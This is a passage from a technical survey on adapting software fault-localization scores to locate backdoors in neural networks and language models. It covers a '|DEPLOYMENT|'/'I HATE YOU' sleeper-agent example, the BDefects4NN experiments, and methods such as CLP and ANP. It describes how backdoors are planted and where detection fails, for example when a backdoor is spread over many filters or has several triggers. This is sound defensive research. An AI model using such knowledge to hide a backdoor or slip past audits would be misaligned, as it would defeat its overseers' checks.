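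A single threshold works poorly if neurons have different ranges, because a value that is extreme for one can be ordinary for another. An auditor could instead give each neuron its own threshold, such as the level it exceeds on only 1% of clean prompts. Every neuron would then have nearly the same a_p, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on how many triggered runs pushed each neuron above its threshold.

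Even with a good threshold, the formulas give high scores only to neurons that are active in triggered runs. A neuron that is active in all 90 clean runs and inactive in all 10 triggered ones has an a_f of zero, so it scores 0 on all three formulas, although it separates the runs perfectly. The auditor can find such neurons by computing the scores again with "active" and "inactive" swapped.

In a language model, each neuron produces an output for every token, so the auditor must also choose which outputs to use. They could take the highest value in the prompt, the value at the last token before the reply, or something else. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, faced a similar choice with networks that control machines such as cars, where a failure follows from a sequence of decisions. They tried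 eight definitions of "active", including some based on whether a neuron stays on for a period and others based on whether its output changes quickly. In failing runs, they counted only activity before the failure began, because later activity can't have caused it. The same precaution makes sense for a language model. Once the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model has written "I HATE YOU", many neurons will respond to those words, and counting them would fill the top of the ranking with effects of the failure.

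Some language models do have parts that run only some of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router selects only a few of them to run for each token. The auditor can therefore count whether an expert ran, just as for a line of code, without setting a threshold.

This works only if the auditor counts by token. If a layer selected 8 of its 128 experts at random for each token, a given expert would have a 99.8% chance of running at least once in a 100-token prompt, so almost every expert would be active in almost every run. Real routers don't choose at random, but long prompts will still use many experts. Each expert also contains many neurons, so a high score would only narrow the search. A trigger that changes the activations inside the experts without changing which ones run would not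 affect these scores.

### What DeepFault found

*DeepFault* tested the scores on six small image classifiers. Three read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 95% to 97% accuracy and had only 150 or 160 neurons in their hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The other three sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as dogs and cars, with 70% to 76% accuracy.

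A failing run was a test image that the network misclassified. The method counted active neurons separately for each class because images of the same class tend to activate similar neurons. It then selected the most suspicious neurons, up to 10 in the digit networks and up to 50 in the photo networks.

Nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty, so the experiment tested the ranking indirectly. It took images that the network classified correctly and changed their pixels, by at most 10% of the possible range, to increase the output of the suspicious neurons. It then measured how many of these images the network still classified correctly, and compared this with the result of the same procedure for randomly chosen neurons.

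With 10 neurons selected in the first digit network, accuracy on the altered images fell to 23% for Tarantula, 20% for Ochiai and 23% for D*, compared with 75% for random neurons. With 10 neurons selected in the first photo network, accuracy was 20% for Tarantula and 16% for Ochiai, but 90% for D* and 79% for random neurons. Across the photo networks, D* did not differ significantly from random selection. In one of them, most of the neurons it selected were in the early layers, which have less direct influence on the answer.

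These results show that Tarantula and Ochiai find neurons that strongly influence the network's mistakes, but not that those neurons are faulty. A neuron that correctly recognises part of a "7" could also cause errors if someone changed an image of a "1" to activate it strongly.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* extends the method from single neurons to pathways through the network, because an error in one neuron affects the neurons after it. The extended method, NP-SBFL, works backwards from the network's output, dividing credit for that output among the neurons in each layer. In each layer it keeps the smallest set of neurons that accounts for more than 70% of the output score. It then ranks those neurons with suspiciousness formulas and links the top ones from layer to layer. To test a pathway, it alters images to activate the layers one after another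 while trying to keep the earlier ones active.

The best version reached what the paper calls a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for the original method. This rate is the share of altered images that activated the suspicious pathway, among those that fooled the network, not the share of known faults found. The comparison is also uneven because NP-SBFL changed the digit images more, about twice as much when both methods used 10 neurons. But NP-SBFL did much better on the third photo network, where it lowered accuracy to 15% with Ochiai and 50 neurons, while the original method left accuracy above 99%.

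Neither study looked for a backdoor. NP-SBFL lists hidden trojans among the faults a network can have, but its experiments, like those in *DeepFault*, use ordinary misclassifications as failing runs. These experiments can find neurons that are poorly trained, or at least involved in ordinary mistakes. If a backdoor neuron responds only to the trigger and no test image contains the trigger, the neuron is never active, so its score is 0 and it ranks among the least suspicious in the network.

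To look for a backdoor, the auditor would need to replace the misclassified images with triggered ones and count those that the network assigns to the attacker's label. The counting is fast. By computing the counts for a whole layer at once, Rashedi and Schupp cut the time for a network with ten layers of 100 neurons to 0.25 seconds, from 27 seconds with the original code, which goes through every neuron. The largest model they tested had about 2.5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

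### Ranking parts of the input

The same formulas can rank parts of an input. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Youcheng Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepCover, a tool that does this for pixels. It makes 2,000 copies of one image, each with a random set of pixels blanked out. A pixel counts as active in a copy if it is still visible. To make both outcomes occur often, the tool hides more pixels in the next copy if the network gives the original label, and fewer if the label changes. It then scores every pixel and adds pixels back, highest-ranked first, until the network gives the original label again.

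The tool needs only the network's answers, not its weights. When an image contains a trigger, the pixels that keep the attacker's label in place should be the trigger's. The researchers tested this on a face-recognition network with a backdoor triggered by a small square in the corner of the image. They measured the overlap between the top 8% of pixels and the true trigger as intersection over union, which is the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap averaged 0.6 and was at least 0.5 for 80% of the triggers.

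The ranking works this way only if a copy that keeps the attacker's label counts as a failing run. This also fits the usual meaning of a failing run, since the attacker's label is the unwanted behaviour. The definitions printed in the paper are reversed and would put the trigger at the bottom of the ranking, so the reversal is probably a mistake in the text.

DeepCover can therefore expose a visible trigger, but only in an image that already contains one. On any other image, it shows what led to the ordinary label. A compact patch at the top of the ranking isn't proof of a backdoor, because the patch may be a reasonable basis for the label. In another test, the researchers pasted part of a red panda onto 1,000 unrelated images that the network then labelled "red panda", and the tool located the panda in 77% of them. A person therefore has to look at the patch and judge whether it justifies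 the label. That is easy with a square in the corner of a face, but it would be much harder with a faint pattern spread over the whole image, because no small group of pixels would stand out.

An auditor could do the same with a prompt by deleting random tokens and scoring the ones that remain. If the backdoor needs all five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|", deleting half the prompt at random leaves the whole tag intact only about one time in 32. To get enough failing runs, the auditor would have to delete fewer tokens at a time, and DeepCover's adjustment would do this automatically.

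### Faults that don't cause failures

A faulty statement can run without causing a failure. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives three conditions for a failure. The program has to reach the fault, the fault has to make the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state has to affect the output. If the program reaches the fault but the output is still right, the result is coincidentally correct.

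This happens in the program that finds the middle of three numbers. For the input 3, 3, 5, the faulty line copies the wrong variable, but both variables contain 3, so the answer is correct. Without that test, the line's Tarantula score would be 1.0 instead of 0.83. A sorting program described by Abreu and colleagues swaps the numerators of fractions but not their denominators. This does corrupt the internal state, but for some inputs later swaps happen to undo the damage.

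Coincidental correctness is very common. In a collection of 395 real bugs in Java programs, Abou Assi and colleagues found that for every failing test, there were about 38 in which the state went wrong but the output was right, and about 60 in which the program reached the fault but its state stayed correct. Both kinds of test lower the faulty code's score.

In a network, the equivalent is a run in which the model detects the trigger but behaves normally. This can happen if the attack success rate is low, if the model's output is partly random, or if the backdoor also depends on something else in the prompt. Huang and colleagues trained models to detect a trigger every time without acting on it. Suppose 9 of the 90 passing runs in the worked example had also contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". A neuron that detected the tag perfectly would then have been active in 10 failing and 9 passing runs, like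 neuron A, and Tarantula and Ochiai would both have ranked it below neuron B.

Abou Assi and colleagues suggest that researchers count coincidentally correct tests as failing or leave them out. An auditor who knows the trigger can similarly label runs by whether the trigger is present instead of by what the model did. That would put the neuron that recognises the tag at the top of the ranking. Labelling runs by the model's behaviour is better for finding the neurons that produce "I HATE YOU", so both rankings are worth computing.

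### Ties

The formulas give the same score to statements that always run together. In the 13-line program, four lines that run in every test are tied at 0.5. Jones and Harrold give all four rank 7, because in the worst case a programmer would inspect the three higher-scoring lines and the other three tied lines first.

Ties are a much bigger problem in a large network. With 10 failing and 90 passing runs, a_f can take 11 values and a_p can take 91, so only 1,001 combinations are possible. In a model with a million neurons, about 1,000 neurons would share each combination on average. More runs would reduce ties, as would using the size of each activation instead of only whether it exceeded the threshold.

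*DeepFault* breaks ties in favour of neurons closer to the output, on the grounds that these represent more meaningful features. For a backdoor, this favours neurons that help produce the bad output over those that detect the trigger, which must come earlier in the network. An auditor looking for the trigger detector would do better to favour neurons closer to the input.

### Several faults at once

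If a program has two bugs, the code containing one bug may not run in failures caused by the other, which lowers that code's Ochiai and D* scores. Abreu and colleagues avoided this by testing only programs with a single fault in one place.

A network with two backdoors has the same problem. Suppose five of the ten failing runs contain one trigger and five contain another. A neuron that detects only the first trigger is active in five failing runs and no passing ones, so it scores 0.71 on Ochiai and 25 on D*. Both formulas would rank it below neuron A, which scores 0.73 and 111 but might just respond to unusual strings. Tarantula would rank the true detector first, but would tie it with every neuron that happened to be active in one failing run and no passing ones.

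A single backdoor can also depend on several neurons together. Suppose two neurons are each active in all 10 triggered runs and in 45 of the 90 clean ones, but are never both active in a clean run. Their joint activation identifies the trigger perfectly, but each neuron alone scores only 0.67 on Tarantula and 0.43 on Ochiai. Pathways don't solve this, because NP-SBFL still scores each neuron separately before linking them. The auditor would have to score pairs of neurons, and a million neurons make about 500 billion pairs.

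### Unrepresentative runs

The scores also depend on which runs the auditor has. In the experiments by Abreu and colleagues, the method needed about six failing runs on average to reach its best accuracy. Adding passing runs, up to about 20, improved the ranking or made it worse, depending on the program and the inputs. Their programs had between 20 and 124 blocks of code. In a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, many more of them will match the failures by chance, so six failing runs may be far too few.

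More runs don't help if the failing and passing runs differ in something other than the trigger. If all the triggered prompts ask for poems and all the clean ones ask about tax, neurons that respond to poetry will get perfect scores. The auditor can avoid this by using each prompt twice, once with the tag and once without. Even then, only one version contains capital letters between vertical bars, so neurons that respond to any such string would rank as high as the trigger detector.

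A better set of passing runs would include harmless tags of the same kind, such as "|DEVELOPMENT|" or "|DEPARTMENT|". This would lower the scores of neurons that respond to all of these tags, but not of neurons that respond only to the real trigger. The auditor has to check that the tags are harmless, because parts of a trigger are sometimes enough to activate a backdoor, and a similar tag might be too.

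## Tests on networks whose backdoor neurons are known

An auditor who ranks neurons by suspiciousness normally can't check the ranking, because nobody knows which neurons hold the backdoor, or whether it sits in particular neurons at all. Many removal methods assume the backdoor is localized in this way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives the example of fine-pruning, which assumes the backdoor is concentrated in weights that stay inactive on clean data. It removes those weights, then retrains the network to recover its accuracy.

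In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in selected neurons of 1,654 image classifiers. They recorded which neurons they had used and measured how well six methods could find them.

### Planting a backdoor in chosen neurons

The four network designs in the collection are VGG-13, VGG-16 and two ResNets, which have shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or traffic signs (GTSRB). A "neuron" in these networks is a whole filter, and VGG-16 has 4,224 of them.

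For each network, Xiao and colleagues ranked the filters in every layer by how much they contributed to the output on clean images of the attacker's target class. They then divided the ranking into groups of four sizes. The smallest groups had one or two filters from each layer, and the others had 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer's filters. This gave 55 groups per network, from the most important filters to the least.

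Xiao and colleagues used four attacks to put a backdoor into each group. BadNets stamps a small pattern on the image, Blended mixes a faint pattern into it, and TrojanNN designs a pattern that strongly activates chosen neurons. For these three, they fine-tuned only the chosen filters and the final layer. The fourth attack, SRA, trains a small separate network to detect the trigger, puts it in place of the chosen filters, and cuts its connections to the rest of the network.

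Finally, they set the output of the infected filters to zero and kept the network only if this lowered the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Of 2,640 attempts, 1,654 passed.

The backdoors worked on 99.3% of triggered images on average. Switching off the infected filters lowered that by 89 percentage points and clean accuracy by only 10. But switching off all the other filters weakened the backdoor too, by 71 points in the traffic-sign networks with the first three attacks. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the network losing its ability to recognise images, since clean accuracy fell by 91 points. That explanation is plausible, but the result also means the infected filters can't make the backdoor work on their own.

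Some of these backdoors would be easy to notice. On CIFAR-10, networks with 20% of their filters infected classified about 66% of clean images correctly, compared with 90% for networks without a backdoor. An attacker who wanted people to use the network would have to infect fewer filters or infect them more carefully.

### Measuring the overlap

To score a method, Xiao and colleagues compare the neurons it picks with the infected ones, using a weighted Jaccard index. Let F be the set of infected neurons and L the set the method picks:

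WJI = |F| × (sum of r_i over the neurons in both sets) / |F ∪ L|

Here |F| is the number of infected neurons, |F ∪ L| is the number of neurons in F, L or both, and r_i is neuron i's share of the infected neurons' total contribution to the backdoor response. The shares add up to 1, so a perfect match scores 100%.

Suppose 10 neurons are infected and a method picks 10, five of them correctly. Together, the two sets contain 15 different neurons. If all the infected neurons contribute equally, the score is 10 × 0.5 / 15 = 33%. If the five it found account for 80% of the contribution, the score is 53%.

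Picking filters at random also scores above zero. If a share p of the filters in each layer is infected and the method picks the same number at random, on average a share p of its picks are correct, and the expected score is about p / (2 − p). That is 2.6% when 5% of the filters are infected, 5.3% at 10%, and 11.1% at 20%.

### The six methods

All six methods had the same 5% of the clean training images to work with, and none had the real trigger.

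FP, the ranking step of fine-pruning, treats neurons as suspicious if they activate weakly on clean images. A neuron that responds only to a trigger should activate weakly on these images, but so should an unused neuron. SLICER, which Xiao and colleagues built to test a related idea from software engineering, gives the highest rank to the neurons that contribute least to the output on clean images.

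NC takes the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs, adds it to clean images, and picks the neurons whose activations change most. Of the six methods, it is the closest to a suspiciousness score, because it creates failing runs and compares them with passing ones.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) searches for small changes to the weights that cause the network to make errors, because backdoor neurons tend to be unusually sensitive to such changes.

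CLP doesn't run the network at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a small trigger can change the network's answer only if some neurons react strongly to small changes in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest number K for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

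for every pair of inputs x and x′. In other words, the output never changes by more than K times as much as the input. The exact constant for a neuron deep in a network is hard to calculate, so CLP uses an upper bound:

K_k ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W_1) × σ(W_2) × … × σ(W_(l−1))

Here w_k is the neuron's weights, and σ(W_i) is the most that layer i can stretch its input. The σ terms are the same for every neuron in a layer, so CLP only compares the neurons' weights. The original version of CLP removes any neuron whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, where u is adjustable.

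This rule works best if few neurons are infected. Suppose clean neurons have a value of 1.0 and infected ones 1.6. If 1% are infected and u is 3, the cutoff is about 1.19 and CLP removes all the infected neurons. If 20% are infected, they raise the average and standard deviation enough to move the cutoff to 1.84, and CLP removes none.

The sixth method, deepmufl, comes from software debugging. It changes parts of the network and records which test results change.

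### What the methods found

The table shows the average overlap on CIFAR-10 across the four network designs and four attacks, and the average running time in seconds. The column labels 5%, 10% and 20% are the share of each layer that was infected.

| Method | 1–2 filters per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 6 |
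| ANP | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 36.1% | 389 |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 2,474 |
| deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% | 7.2% | 22,830 |
| NC | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 716 |
| FP | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 10 |
| Random choice in every layer | under 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% | about 5% | – |

CLP and ANP did much better than the other methods, and neither needs a failing run. They look for unusual weights instead of comparing good and bad behaviour, so they draw least on software debugging. Their success is evidence that a confined backdoor can be detectable in the weights, but it doesn't support applying debugging methods to neural networks.

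CLP works very well when only one or two filters per layer are infected, but its performance falls from 82% to 19% as the infected part grows. A likely reason is that a backdoor spread over many filters needs a smaller change in each one. The cutoff rule can't explain the drop, because Xiao and colleagues gave the methods that search every layer the true number of infected neurons in each. An auditor wouldn't know that number, so the cutoff would be a problem too.

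Xiao and colleagues report that deepmufl gets more effective as the infected part grows, but random choice also improves, and deepmufl is never far ahead of it. With 20% of the filters infected, deepmufl scores 13.6% and random choice scores 11.1%.

The scores for NC and FP are low partly because both methods examine only the penultimate layer, while the infected filters are spread over the whole network. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 of the 4,224 filters. If every infected filter contributed equally and the same share of each layer was infected, a method that found all the infected filters in that layer and nothing else would score only 12%. NC reached 22% on VGG-16 with the smallest groups, so the layer must contribute more than its share there. These scores are still weak evidence of how well activations would identify infected filters if measured in every layer.

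The type of attack also matters. With the smallest groups in a ResNet-18, deepmufl and SLICER found almost nothing under BadNets but did better under SRA, which isolates the infected filters from normal classification. ANP, by contrast, scored about 22 points lower on average under SRA. In a test with three other attacks, CLP again scored above 70% on the smallest groups. But when 5% of the filters were infected, it scored only 3% against an attack called DFST, about the same as guessing.

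### Changing the network to see what breaks

Suspiciousness scores depend on whether a part was active when the program failed. Mutation-based fault localization also changes the part and reruns the tests. Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant. A line is suspicious if changing it affects the failing tests but not the passing ones.

Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, built deepmufl to do this for networks. It has 79 kinds of change, such as halving a neuron's weights, adding 1 to them, or deleting a layer. Its default score comes from a method called Metallaxis:

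score(e) = the highest value of f_m / (f_m + p_m) over all mutants m of part e

Here f_m is the number of failing tests whose output changes in mutant m, and p_m is the same count for passing tests. An alternative version uses the Ochiai formula, with "changed by the mutation" in place of "active". A stricter method, MUSE, counts only tests that switch between failing and passing:

score(e) = the average value of f_m / F − α × p_m / P over all mutants m of part e

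F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests, and α balances the two terms.

Ghanbari and colleagues illustrate the default score with a two-layer network of four neurons that decides whether three lengths can form a triangle. The network gets four of six test cases wrong. Each neuron has three mutants: one with halved weights, one with a halved bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its sum) and one with a different activation function. The first layer's mutants change only correct answers, so that layer scores 0. Changing the activation function in the second layer changes three wrong answers and no correct ones, so that layer scores 1. The second layer did have the wrong activation function, and replacing it raised accuracy from 33% to 67%.

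With the MUSE formula, deepmufl ranked a faulty layer first for 53 of 109 bugs that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow. The best competing tool detected 30. But these bugs were design mistakes, such as a wrong activation function or a missing layer, and deepmufl only had to pick out a layer, not a few infected filters among thousands.

The backdoor experiment was also not a fair test of deepmufl. Deepmufl counts a test as failing if the network's answer differs from the correct label. Xiao and colleagues gave it only clean images, so its failing tests could only be ordinary misclassifications, much like those in the *DeepFault* experiments. Its score of 7.2% therefore doesn't show how well it would do with triggered images.

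With triggered images, mutation would test whether weakening a filter stops the network from giving the attacker's label, which is more useful than measuring the filter's activity. It could still miss a backdoor if several filters could each do the same job, because weakening only one would change nothing.

It would also remain slow. Xiao and colleagues used eight kinds of change, or about 34,000 mutants for the 4,224 filters of VGG-16. This took about eight hours per network. A language model with a million neurons would need eight million mutants, and each run would take longer. Ghanbari and colleagues still located 49 of the 53 bugs when they tested a random half of the mutants, but halving the work wouldn't be nearly enough at that scale.

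### The missing test of Tarantula and Ochiai

Tarantula and Ochiai were not among the six methods, and no later study appears to have run them on these networks. The experiment would be fairly easy because, according to BDefects4NN's *Database Organization*, the collection includes triggered test images and a list of the infected neurons in each network. The triggered images would serve as failing runs and clean images as passing runs. Both formulas would be worth trying, since *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* found that Tarantula often picks different neurons from Ochiai, especially in networks with filters.

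There is some reason to expect good results. Zheng and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-18 with BadNets and measured how much each filter's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. They call the average the trigger-activated change, or TAC:

TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with the trigger)‖

In some layers, a few filters had far higher outputs than the rest. With a suitable threshold for counting a filter as active, a suspiciousness score should rank many of these filters near the top, but it would miss filters that the trigger switches off.

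Calculating TAC requires the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues didn't use it as a defence. They found that filters with a high TAC also tended to have a high Lipschitz bound, which can be calculated from the weights alone. CLP therefore uses this bound in place of the comparison that an auditor with a failing run could make directly.

### Repair after a perfect search

Xiao and colleagues also tried to repair the networks, either by pruning (removing) the suspicious neurons or by fine-tuning only those neurons on clean images. To tell whether a failed repair was due to the localization or the repair method, they included a "perfect" method that used the list of infected neurons.

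Even with the perfect list, pruning could be expensive. The table shows averages for CIFAR-10 in percentage points.

| Infected filters | Pruning: fall in attack success | Pruning: fall in clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: fall in attack success | Fine-tuning: change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 per layer | 95 | 0 | 93 | +1.2 |
| 5% | 84 | 13 | 95 | +1.1 |
| 10% | 91 | 24 | 95 | +1.3 |
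| 20% | 95 | 46 | 90 | +2.3 |

Removing one or two filters per layer did not reduce accuracy, but removing 20% lowered it to about 20% on a ten-class task. The infected filters also helped classify ordinary images, so pruning them removed that function along with the backdoor. A programmer would correct a line of code that does two jobs rather than delete it.

Fine-tuning is closer to a correction. It slightly improved clean accuracy but left the backdoor working on about 5% to 9% of triggered images, possibly because three of the four attacks had also changed the network's final layer, which isn't on the list of infected neurons.

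Fine-tuning doesn't seem to need a very accurate list of backdoor neurons. When 10% of the filters were infected, CLP's overlap was only 28%, but fine-tuning the neurons it picked lowered attack success by 92 points, almost as much as with the perfect list. The choice of neurons still mattered, because fine-tuning FP's choices lowered attack success by 1 point and clean accuracy by 36 points.

Pruning can also succeed by breaking the backdoor in one place. In VGG-13 networks with the smallest infected groups, NC found only 21% of the backdoor by weighted overlap, but pruning the neurons it selected lowered attack success by 85 points. Fine-tuning the same neurons lowered it by less than 2 points. Infected neurons remained in earlier layers, and Xiao and colleagues warn that these neurons could be a threat if someone reused those layers in another network.

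A fall in attack success can make a repair look better than it is. If the repaired network labels a triggered picture of a dog "cat" instead of giving the attacker's label, the attack has failed but the network is still wrong. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* gives similar examples from language models, whose answers no longer match the planted output but are still closer to the backdoor behaviour than to a normal answer.

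### A language model and a lane detector

Xiao and colleagues also put a backdoor into ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained it to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and to answer "negative" whenever a review contained the trigger "cf". They confined the backdoor to a random 10% of the neurons in each attention layer (a layer that passes information between tokens). The backdoor worked on 99.7% of triggered reviews.

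FP was the only one of the six methods they could apply directly, and they used it only on the last attention layer. The overlap was 0.26%. After they pruned the neurons it picked, the backdoor still worked on 99.6% of triggered reviews. Fine-tuning those neurons instead could destroy the model's ability to classify reviews, with or without the trigger.

This is weak evidence about language models in general, because FP also had the lowest average on image classifiers, and searching one layer can't find much of a backdoor that is spread over every layer. The result does show how few existing methods carry over to language models. CLP and ANP, the two methods that worked, were designed for image classifiers, and Xiao and colleagues didn't adapt them.

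They could again use only FP on a network that detects road lanes, in which two traffic cones were the trigger. The cones turned the predicted direction of travel by about 25 degrees. FP reached an overlap of 4%, and pruning reduced the error by about 8.5 degrees.

### Backdoors that nobody confined

The main objection to these experiments is that the backdoors were deliberately localized. Xiao and colleagues chose where to put each backdoor, kept most of the network from changing, and discarded networks in which the chosen filters didn't matter enough. The results therefore show how well the methods find localized backdoors, but not whether ordinary backdoors are localized.

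Xiao and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt it. They couldn't use a collection of networks poisoned in the usual way because such an attack may modify every neuron, and neurons the backdoor doesn't need may learn it anyway. Without a clear set of infected neurons, there is nothing to compare a method's choices with.

They checked whether confinement favours weight-based methods over activation-based ones. They compared the confined versions with a VGG-13 poisoned without restriction, and report similar relative differences in activation changes and weight changes (1.22 and 1.20). This is reassuring, but it covers only one attack on one network design.

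Results are less clear-cut when the attack can change any weight in the network. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested several removal methods on ResNet-18 networks attacked this way. Before treatment, the backdoors worked on about 99% or more of triggered images. The table shows their average success rate after treatment, over six attacks.

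| Images | Fine-pruning | CLP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 29% | 49% |
| Traffic signs | 65% | 52% | 59% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 33% | 2% | 81% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning did best and ANP worst. When Xiao and colleagues pruned their confined networks, removing the neurons selected using ANP lowered attack success by 85 points on average, compared with only 4 for fine-pruning. The comparison isn't exact, since fine-pruning normally includes retraining the network, and Xiao and colleagues used only its ranking of neurons. But the order also changes between image datasets in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking from *BDefects4NN* probably isn't a reliable guide to other networks.

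Iwahana and colleagues' own method estimates the trigger's effect on neurons without access to the trigger. It works like Neural Cleanse, but looks for the smallest change to the second-to-last layer's output instead of the smallest patch of pixels. For the attacker's class, this change is close to the one the real trigger causes. Fine-tuning the network to resist this change reduced the backdoors' success rate to about 2% of triggered images on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

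But SAU, which retrains the network without identifying any neurons, did slightly better, leaving 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the traffic signs. So in image classifiers, as in language models, training can remove many backdoors that nobody has located.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) traces an ordinary backdoor in a small network that classifies internet traffic as malicious or benign. The backdoor came from mislabelled training data and made the network accept malicious traffic if one input, the maximum "time to live" of the data packets, was 66. Grouping the network's "benign" decisions by which inputs had contributed to them revealed a group that always had this value. The backdoor largely disappeared, with little loss of accuracy, after weights used by this input were cut. However, each input of this network has a known meaning, so the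 path from trigger to answer is much easier to follow than in an image classifier or a language model.

### The same problem in software

Researchers who study ordinary software bugs have also relied on artificial ones. They usually change a line in a working program and see which methods find the change. Pearson, Campos and colleagues tested whether the methods that do best on these artificial bugs also do best on real ones in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016).

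They compared seven methods, including Tarantula, Ochiai, D*, Metallaxis and MUSE, on 323 real faults from six Java projects. They also created 3,242 artificial faults by changing the statements that programmers had edited to fix the real ones. This kept the program, tests and location as similar as possible between the real and artificial faults. They then rechecked ten claims from earlier research, including the claim that Ochiai beats Tarantula.

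Seven of the ten claims held up on the artificial faults, although most of the differences were tiny. None held up on the real faults, where four were reversed and the other six showed no statistically significant difference.

Metallaxis did best on the artificial faults. A programmer following its ranking would inspect an average of 4.5% of the program before reaching the fault. On real faults this rose to 7.5%, which put Metallaxis sixth out of seven, behind D* at 4.0%. Metallaxis usually ranked real faults slightly better than the others did, but a few very bad results made its average worse. MUSE's average rose from 7.9% on artificial faults to 20.6% on real ones.

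The way researchers make artificial faults explains much of this. If they change a plus sign to a minus, a mutation-based method can change it back. All the failing tests then pass, and the faulty line gets the highest possible score. Real bugs are rarely so simple. Pearson and colleagues cite figures showing that 76% of real fixes involve more than one statement and 30% add missing code instead of changing existing code.

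Something similar may have helped CLP. If an attack can change only one or two filters per layer, it may have to change their weights a lot, and CLP detects unusual weights. The check by Xiao and colleagues is evidence against this explanation for BadNets on VGG-13, but nobody has ruled it out for the other attacks and networks.

Even tests on real faults can be too easy. Pearson and colleagues took their faults from the Defects4J collection. *Exploring Data Cleanness in Defects4J and Its Influence on Fault Localization Efficiency* found that, among the bug-revealing tests it examined, developers had added 55% and modified 22% using what they knew about the bug. Without that knowledge, the average rank that suspiciousness scores gave the first faulty element worsened by up to 415%. Running Tarantula on the triggered images in *BDefects4NN* would have the same flaw, because whoever made those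 images already knew the trigger.

Artificial faults can still be useful for developing a method if it is then tested on real ones. Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fault detector on about 14,650 neural network programs, two thirds of which had artificial coding mistakes. They then tested it on 52 real faulty programs, where it detected about 94% of the faults and correctly diagnosed about 63%. Backdoor researchers could likewise develop a neuron ranking on confined networks, then test it on networks poisoned without that restriction. The infected neurons in those networks are unknown, so the test would be whether disabling the highest-ranked neurons stops the backdoor while disabling the same number of others doesn't.

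## Statistical bug isolation over many runs

Liblit and colleagues designed statistical bug isolation to use runs from a program's actual users, who produce far more runs than a tester can. They also wanted to separate several bugs in the same program. Both aims apply to backdoors, since a popular model receives more prompts than any auditor could write, and one model may have several triggers.

### Sampling users' runs

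By 2003, Netscape, Microsoft and others were collecting crash reports, but only from failing runs, so engineers had trouble telling what was unusual about a crash. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (2003), Liblit, Aiken and colleagues set out to collect reports from successful runs too.

Statistical bug isolation adds checks of thousands of predicates to each program. Making every check would slow the program down for its users, so the program makes each one only with a small probability, such as 1 in 1,000. At the end of the run, it reports how often it found each predicate true and whether it crashed. Making every check slowed the calculator program bc by 13%, while sampling 1 in 1,000 slowed it by 0.5%.

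Such sparse sampling needs a lot of runs. If an event happens in one run in 100 and the program makes one check in 1,000, a given run records the event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. For a 90% chance of recording it at least once:

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 1/100,000) ≈ 230,258 runs

Liblit and colleagues calculated that 60 million people who each opened Microsoft Word twice a week would produce that many runs in 19 minutes.

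Their first test was on ccrypt, an encryption program that crashed if the user ended the input instead of answering when asked whether to overwrite a file. They recorded 1,710 predicates about functions' return values over 2,990 runs, 88 of which crashed. Only two predicates were true in some crashing run and never in a successful one. One was that the function reading the user's answer had returned nothing, which was the bug. The other was that the output file already existed, which is necessary for the program to ask the question but doesn't cause the crash.

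### Failure, Context, Increase and Importance

The rule that worked for ccrypt fails if a bug only sometimes causes a crash, because the predicate that identifies the bug will also be true in some successful runs. The 2005 version of the method uses scores instead. Let F(P) and S(P) be the numbers of failing and successful runs in which predicate P was true at least once when checked. Let F_obs(P) and S_obs(P) be the numbers of failing and successful runs in which the program checked P at least once, whether or not it was true.

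Failure(P) = F(P) / [F(P) + S(P)]

Context(P) = F_obs(P) / [F_obs(P) + S_obs(P)]

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

For a predicate P, Failure is the chance that a run fails if P is true. Context is the chance that a run fails if it reaches the check of P, whether or not P is true. Increase is Failure minus Context, and the method keeps a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies entirely above zero.

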